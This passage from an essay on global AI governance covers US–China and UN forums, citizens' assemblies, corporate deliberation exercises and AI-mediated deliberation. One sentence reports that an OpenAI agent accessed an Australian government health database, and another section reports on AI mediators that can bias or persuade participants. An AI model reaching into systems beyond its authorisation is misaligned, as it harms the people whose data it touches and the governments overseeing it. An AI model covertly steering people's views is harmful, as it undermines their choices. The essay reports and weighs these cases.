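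If both governments keep to it, this goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the public description comes from an American official on television. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese statement from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi urges the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". "Major" and "involved" could also mean many things, since even a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved.

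The agreement also did nothing to slow the competition. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

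### A vote that split supporters of the UN's panel

On 24 November the General Assembly's economic committee, in which every member state has a seat, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes reports that the UN counted 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft UN resolution on AI, and Brazil, India and China supported it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft calls for wider access to AI in developing countries and opposes a few states and companies monopolising it. It excludes military uses, as Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) also notes. This exclusion suits Russia,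 which is fighting a war and sees no need for more limits on military AI.

The reasons countries gave for their votes were more complicated than support for or opposition to the UN's work on AI. In February, the Assembly had appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In November, the EU's members voted against a text whose stated purpose was to support that panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted for it but asked other countries to respect the tasks the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

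Zambia's reason for abstaining may be the most telling. Its delegation pointed out that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Governments that can't afford to send an expert to New York gain little from having a seat there.

Some of the division had little to do with AI. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts that session, including one on sand and dust storms, which the United States opposed because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. Disputes like this will make it hard for governments to agree on AI, even if they all see the danger.

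Talks on military AI are moving even more slowly. In 2023, Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control. In November 2026, 72news.ru reported that governments had postponed UN discussions on regulating AI weapons until 2028.

### How the forums compare

The table compares the forums on how quickly they can act, whom they include, whether they can make binding decisions, how well they understand AI, and whether they can detect or punish cheating.

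| Forum | Speed | Inclusion | Authority | Expertise | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Slow; new bodies took almost two years | Every member state | Can only recommend | Little of its own | Cannot punish cheating |
| Security Council | Days or weeks if the permanent members agree | 15 states | Can bind every country | Relies on invited speakers | Can impose sanctions, but not against a veto |
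| Scientific panel | About two months for its brief on agents | 40 experts from around the world | None | Strong | Depends on what companies disclose |
| Global Dialogue | One meeting a year | 163 delegations and over 1,000 organisations | None | Broad but uneven | None |
| AI summits | Roughly one a year | Whoever the host invites | Voluntary promises | Fairly strong | Bad publicity |
| US-China talks | Three leaders' meetings in 2026 | Two states | Each can bind its own companies | Potentially strong | No agreed inspections |

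These are judgements. The fastest forum in the table has not necessarily achieved the most. Trump and Xi met three times in seven months but agreed only on a channel, some talks and a promise about military decisions. They could probably do much more if both wanted to, whereas the General Assembly couldn't impose a slowdown even if all 193 members voted for one.

Compliance is the weakest point of every forum. The 1987 missile treaty depended on inspectors who could count missiles, but no forum has sent inspectors into a data centre. The panel could help governments decide what inspectors should look for, but it would need information that companies now share mainly with a few governments and outside testers, if they share it at all.

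### Too slow or too young?

One view is that the forums open to all countries have already failed. They took almost two years to arrange a two-day meeting, and their members then split over a text that would not have changed how companies build AI. Trump's government won't accept global rules. China, which supports them in speeches, has not offered to let anyone inspect its laboratories. Delay is also more dangerous here than in most UN business, since a treaty on an AI system that has already escaped human control would be too late. People who hold this view would put their effort into talks between the United States and China, and perhaps a small group of allies.

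The more hopeful reading is that these bodies are very young. The panel's members took up their posts in February 2026, and the Dialogue has met once. Climate policy is a rough comparison. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention in 1992. The IPCC, which many governments trusted, helped them agree on what the problem was. But global emissions kept rising for decades after the convention, so the comparison supports a pessimistic reading at least as much.

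Universal forums can also offer legitimacy that a deal between two governments lacks. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia isn't part of the US-China channel, and no publicly reported term of it obliges either government to warn a third country. At the UN, Australia can at least demand an explanation and ask others to support a rule. A country that helped set a limit might also be more willing to help enforce it, for example by refusing to host a data centre for a company trying to avoid it.

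However, legitimacy has little effect until there is a decision to legitimise. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue could have produced a slowdown in 2026, however well they worked. The most plausible route to one is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries can then join, criticise and help to monitor through the UN. The Center on International Cooperation similarly describes the UN's universal processes as the place where separate efforts might eventually meet. Under such an agreement, Peru and Nigeria would still be reacting to terms that others had set, but this would be better than having no forum in which to react.

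### Identity or interests?

Someone who thinks humanity needs a common identity might see all this as confirmation, since delegates represent nations and therefore defend national interests. In speaking of a "globalist scheme", Trump treats loyalty to the world as a threat to his country, and Macron's worry about vassals is also about which countries rule others.

Conflicting interests better explain countries' positions. The United States leads in AI and rejects limits, while China is behind and calls for them. Most European countries have few frontier companies to lose and want mandatory rules. Many developing countries want the technology, and Zambia wants money for travel. You could predict most of these positions from each country's place in the AI race, without knowing how its people feel towards humanity.

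The alliances also shifted with the subject. European governments opposed the United States over mandatory safety measures in September and voted with it against Russia's draft in November, though how much Europeans and Americans identify with each other can't have changed much in two months. The two governments whose peoples perhaps identify least with each other were the ones that agreed on an incident channel, because each had reason to fear a misunderstanding.

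Identity may still matter at an earlier stage, because it affects what governments think their interests are. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Americans who saw the Chinese as part of the same "us" might not regard a Chinese lead in AI as a disaster. But this would take a very large change in feeling, and Trump has rejected rules that America's allies want, which suggests that friendship alone wouldn't be enough.

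Neither explanation fits the change in American policy. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote. The United States already led in AI then, and its people were no closer to the rest of humanity than they are now. The government has since changed, and with it the official view of the danger. Guterres thinks that AI could escape human control, while Trump compares such warnings to climate predictions that he considers false. If Trump and Xi both came to believe that neither could control the next generation of AI systems, each would see a limit as being in his own country's interest.

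## Whether people across the world can deliberate together

Trump and Xi could agree to limit AI without asking anyone else, including their own citizens. Supporters of global citizens' assemblies want ordinary people, chosen by lottery from all over the world, to take part directly in such decisions. The first global assembly met in 2021 to discuss climate change, and another met in 2026. Public deliberation on AI has been more limited, and an AI company has paid for some of it.

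### A lottery of places

There is no list of the world's people to draw names from, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly started by choosing locations by lottery. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how they used a NASA database of population density to pick 100 points on the globe. They looked for an organisation near each point to act as a "community host". Each host had to find four to six people willing to take part, by knocking on doors or approaching strangers in the street. From this pool of 675, a second lottery chose one person for each point, so that the group roughly matched the world's population by age, gender, education and opinion on climate change. About a third of those chosen had never been to school or had left before they were 12.

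*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the assembly. Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees, so her team wasn't fully independent, but they wrote frankly about what went wrong. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and the people they recruited. Some hosts recruited friends anyway, often because pandemic lockdowns kept them from knocking on doors. One host in Latin America refused to approach people in the street because a stranger might be a criminal. People who already knew someone in a campaign group therefore had a better chance of selection than their neighbours.

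### How many seats each country gets

If a country has a share *p* of the world's population, a population-weighted lottery for 100 seats gives it 100*p* seats on average and a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ chance of getting none. The table applies these formulas to eight countries. The figures are approximate because the organisers also capped how many points could fall in one place.

| Country | Share of world population | Expected seats | Chance of no seat | Seats in 2021 |
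|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.2% | 18.2 | Almost zero | 18 |
| India | 17.8% | 17.8 | Almost zero | 18 |
| United States | 4.3% | 4.3 | 1% | 5 |
| Nigeria | 2.6% | 2.6 | 7% | 3 |
| Japan | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% | 0 |
| Peru | 0.43% | 0.43 | 65% | 0 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 0.07 | 93% | 1 |
| Tuvalu | 0.00013% | 0.00013 | 99.99% | 0 |

The seven most populous countries received 54 of the 100 seats, including 36 for China and India. About three quarters of the world's countries had none. Chance mattered a good deal for medium-sized countries, so Japan and Mexico, with more than 120 million people each, had no seat, while Singapore had one.

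When members are drawn by population, Tuvalu could expect one about once in every 8,000 assemblies. In the UN General Assembly, which gives every state the same weight, its vote equals India's. A draw by population gives every person roughly the same chance, but it can easily miss those with the most to lose. The 2021 draw selected no Pacific island, although rising seas threaten several of them. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, which would give Peru about four seats but hardly help Tuvalu, so small countries would need reserved places.

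It is less obvious who has the most to lose from AI. The 2021 draw gave 23 seats to the United States and China, whose companies would have to slow down, and 77 to the rest of the world. An American might call that split unfair, and a Peruvian might ask why her country had no part in a decision about her future.

### Sixty-eight hours online

The assembly met on Zoom for 68 hours over 12 weeks, from October to December 2021. Its 99 members spent most of that time in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. They read a booklet and watched recorded talks by experts, and each member received $600. Total funding was $972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, according to the organisers' own account (Global Assembly, 2022). That is just under $10,000 per member, though some of it paid for other activities. Only one member dropped out, even though some had to borrow generators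 or travel to another village to get online.

The organisers used English as the common language, and 64 percent of members needed an interpreter. Members sometimes spoke at length and heard their interpreters reduce what they had said to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that a woman's interpreter was giving opinions she hadn't expressed. Several members felt intimidated because they didn't speak English, and thought English speakers dominated the conversation.

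Curato and colleagues found that members learned a lot but seldom challenged each other. Many saw the assembly as a classroom and the facilitator as the teacher. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but said nothing for fear of offending a Chinese member of the group. When they were recruited, 32 percent of members said climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no climate change denial in the discussions they studied. The evidence may have persuaded the doubters, or they may have kept quiet, as Mouffe's criticism of consensus would suggest.

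This matters for AI because disagreements about it are sharper. A group that avoids mentioning a coal plant would struggle to discuss whether China or the United States should give up its chance to lead in AI.

### What governments did with the declaration

The members approved a declaration by majority vote. Among other things, they asked governments in it to enforce the Paris climate agreement, share the burden according to each country's means and past emissions, and protect nature from "ecocide", or large-scale destruction. Ecocide was among the subjects members discussed most, but they didn't look closely at how a law against it would work.

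They presented a draft on the first day of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. António Guterres endorsed the assembly, and Scotland's first minister spoke at the launch. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly affected climate policy. Mellier and Wilson, who helped organise it and had reason to claim more, also conclude in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that its influence on institutions was probably limited.

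No government had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond to it. National assemblies often have such a promise. Ireland's parliament set up the citizens' assembly that discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017, then considered its recommendations and put a constitutional change to a referendum. The 2021 declaration was also too general to fit anything governments were negotiating in Glasgow, and many of the organisers knew much more about public participation than about climate diplomacy.

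### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The successor assembly was in a slightly better position. Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, describes it in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). The 105 members, from more than 60 countries and territories, met online twice a week for seven weeks. This time the lottery slightly favoured the Global South and places more vulnerable to climate change. The members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 percent support. They wanted at least three quarters of farming subsidies to reward sustainable practices and governments to phase down industrial animal farming. Support for protecting forests and phasing down this kind of farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions, including among people from communities that raise livestock.

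Wilson writes that nobody engineered this shift. It may well be genuine, but he doesn't mention a comparison group that read the same material without discussing it, or one that heard from different experts. The high agreement on all 22 points could mean that members had found common ground, or that they were as reluctant to disagree as members had been in 2021.

The views of a hundred people are still useful evidence of what the world would think after studying a problem. If 85 percent of 105 randomly chosen people support a proposal, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so a large majority of the world would probably support it too after the same process. We could conclude almost nothing from a vote of 54 to 46, because the margin is then about ten points. The real margins are wider, since hosts didn't recruit at random and some people refuse to take part. People who haven't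 been through the process may also see no reason to accept the conclusions of 105 strangers.

Brazil, which hosted the COP30 climate conference in 2025, supported the new assembly. *People in the Lead*, a page for one of the launch events, describes a plan to invite the assembly's members to report back at UN climate talks in Bonn and at COP31. The 2021 assembly had no such invitation, but governments still don't have to follow the new assembly's recommendations. Brazil also started a wider "Citizens' Track", which was to involve over 100,000 people in 30 countries in its first cycle and perhaps a million by 2028, according to *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*.

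The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the subjects its organisers want to take up. The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, describes other ways to hold a global deliberation on AI, such as linking local dialogues or adding AI to the agenda of existing assemblies. Any of these would take time. The 2026 assembly's sessions alone took seven weeks, while Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. An assembly could help set principles for a slowdown, but it would be too slow to respond to an emergency.

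### Meta's forums on chatbots and agents

Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own AI models, has sponsored several public deliberations with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The deliberations use deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers the same questions without taking part, so the researchers can tell whether opinions would have changed anyway.

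Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI chatbots in October 2023 with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and a control group of 1,108, according to its *Navigating the Future of AI*. Social Media Today reports that majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive effect. Most participants also approved of chatbots using past conversations to improve their answers and behaving like humans, as long as users knew.

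The forum was in effect four national deliberations, because the researchers recruited each country's sample separately. It therefore can't show whether Brazilians and Germans could work out a joint position. It is still encouraging that people in different countries independently reached similar conclusions, though they had to give up little or nothing to agree on questions such as whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a chatbot.

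In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in another forum, this time on AI agents, according to Meta's *Community Forums*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that participants again supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what they remember. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture or region over a standard version for everyone. Participants in the five countries therefore agreed that AI should differ between places. A chatbot's manners can easily vary in this way, but a limit on the most powerful systems would have to be the same everywhere.

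Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says that the forum complements advice from experts and others, and that Meta published the results so that other companies and governments could use them. Neither statement commits Meta to following them. Meta gave its assistant a memory in 2025, which participants had been willing to accept, but it would probably have done this anyway because OpenAI had already begun adding one to ChatGPT. Press scrutiny had a clearer effect. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

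Sponsors also choose the questions. Both forums asked how AI products should behave, which left Meta to decide how powerful to make them and how quickly to develop them.

Anthropic is a better example of a company acting on what the public said. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. Researchers trained an experimental model on the results, and Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. This was a small change, and the exercise consulted only people living in the United States.

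### Surveys in 70 countries

The Collective Intelligence Project has since reached a much wider group through its Global Dialogues, which are not connected with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every other month, participants answer questions about AI online and give their reasons, and they can say whether they agree with what others have written. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries.

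In the round on AI agents, people liked the convenience but wanted to stay in control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that most thought the companies building agents should bear the main responsibility for what the agents do. People agreed less about regulation, with nearly half wanting stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Views on relationships with AI also differed. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one person in five considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider having one if AI became advanced enough.

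This is closer to a very good survey than to deliberation, the project's term for it. Participants see other people's reasons but don't have to answer them or find a position that the others can accept. The process does include people whom AI companies rarely ask, and it can be repeated every two months, whereas more than four years passed between the two global assemblies. The project aims to turn the answers into tests for AI models, which companies could use without waiting for a treaty.

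### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

AI might also help large numbers of people deliberate. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI system for this in *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons freely.

In a group of about five people, each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements that might express the group's view. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the statements that did best. The participants then rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism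 of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms to write new versions, the system holds another simulated election, and the participants vote again.

The method of counting matters. Suppose there are three drafts, and the system predicts these rankings:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

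The system compares the drafts in pairs. Three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so it would choose B, the compromise. B would come last if only first choices counted.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. But the human mediators were other participants, whom the researchers paid extra for good statements, so the experiment doesn't show that the system is better than a trained professional. People's views also moved closer together. The researchers compare the average change to four people in 100 switching sides on an evenly divided question. They found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of about 200 people.

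When the study appeared, Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that participants, who never spoke to each other, had no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy for people who disagreed with them. She also worried that some minorities might be too small to influence the group's statement but still suffer most from the result. The researchers did find that revised statements took account of dissent, but a group of five can include only a few points of view.

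People may not want an AI mediator. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that participants were less willing to join a discussion led by AI than one led by humans, and expected it to be worse. People who already liked AI were less reluctant. An AI-run assembly on AI could therefore deter many sceptics from joining, which would make its conclusions more favourable to AI than public opinion is.

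Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud argued the same year that systems like this can help people discover where they might agree, but should not produce binding decisions. When everyone in a group can accept a statement, the group has confirmed a prediction about its views, but its members haven't yet made a choice together that they will defend to others. A global agreement on AI would need many people to defend it. In a later essay, Tessler and several colleagues took up Fishkin's long-standing argument that it is hard to combine mass participation, careful discussion and political equality. They think AI mediation could help, because one program can serve thousands of small groups at the same time.

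### When the mediator can persuade

An AI mediator's ability to serve thousands of groups at once also makes it dangerous. While a biased human facilitator affects one group of six, a biased model could push every group in the same direction, and the result would look like a worldwide consensus.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when told how to argue. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate. In the experiment by Jeboda and colleagues, a chatbot did not change how people acted towards immigrants. But in an assembly, a chatbot may only need to change members' opinions, because their only task is to vote.

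A mediator can have this effect without arguing with anyone. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with a biased AI writing assistant tended to express the view it favoured, and moved towards that view in a survey afterwards. The Habermas Machine writes the whole statement. If it put "reckless delay" where a participant had written "pause", the others might not notice.

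Organisers could test for this by randomly giving different groups mediators from different companies. If the groups reached different conclusions about AI, the organisers would know that the mediator mattered. They could also publish the instructions given to each system and let participants read the original opinions alongside the summary. Participants could still ask a chatbot for advice between sessions, and the company that made it might have a large financial interest in the outcome.

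Despite these risks, AI could make the next global assembly much fairer by improving translation. A good automatic translation, with a recording that members can check, would be better than an interpreter who reduces several minutes of speech to a sentence. But automatic translation would probably work worst in languages with little written material, whose speakers already have the least influence.

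### New opinions or a new identity?

Deliberation can change opinions, as the shift on animal farming suggests. It might also lead people who spend weeks solving a problem with strangers from every continent to think of them as "us", as advocates of a common human identity would hope. The boys in Sherif's study became friendlier after working on shared tasks.

The Global Assembly showed some signs of this. The share of members who said they understood the perspectives and concerns of others "very much" rose from 28 to 60 percent, according to Mellier and Wilson. Some members became local activists and saw themselves as messengers for the assembly. But people can understand others without feeling that they belong with them. The surveys also didn't compare members with similar people who hadn't taken part, and people who agree to spend 68 hours discussing the planet's future may already care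 more about humanity than most.

Evidence from the United States suggests that people's feelings towards another group can improve without their identities changing. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Republicans and Democrats rated each other more than ten points higher on a 100-point scale after the event than before, while keeping their party identities.

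The member who kept quiet about the coal plant saw a fellow member partly as a representative of China, even in a group meant to think about humanity. The silence was considerate, but it also shows that national identity affected the discussion. It might have a stronger effect in a discussion of AI, because the two countries with the most to give up are rivals.

Even if taking part created a lasting human identity, it would do so in very few people. The two global assemblies had about 200 members in total. A million participants by 2028 would still be only about one person in 8,000, and most would be meeting people from their own town.
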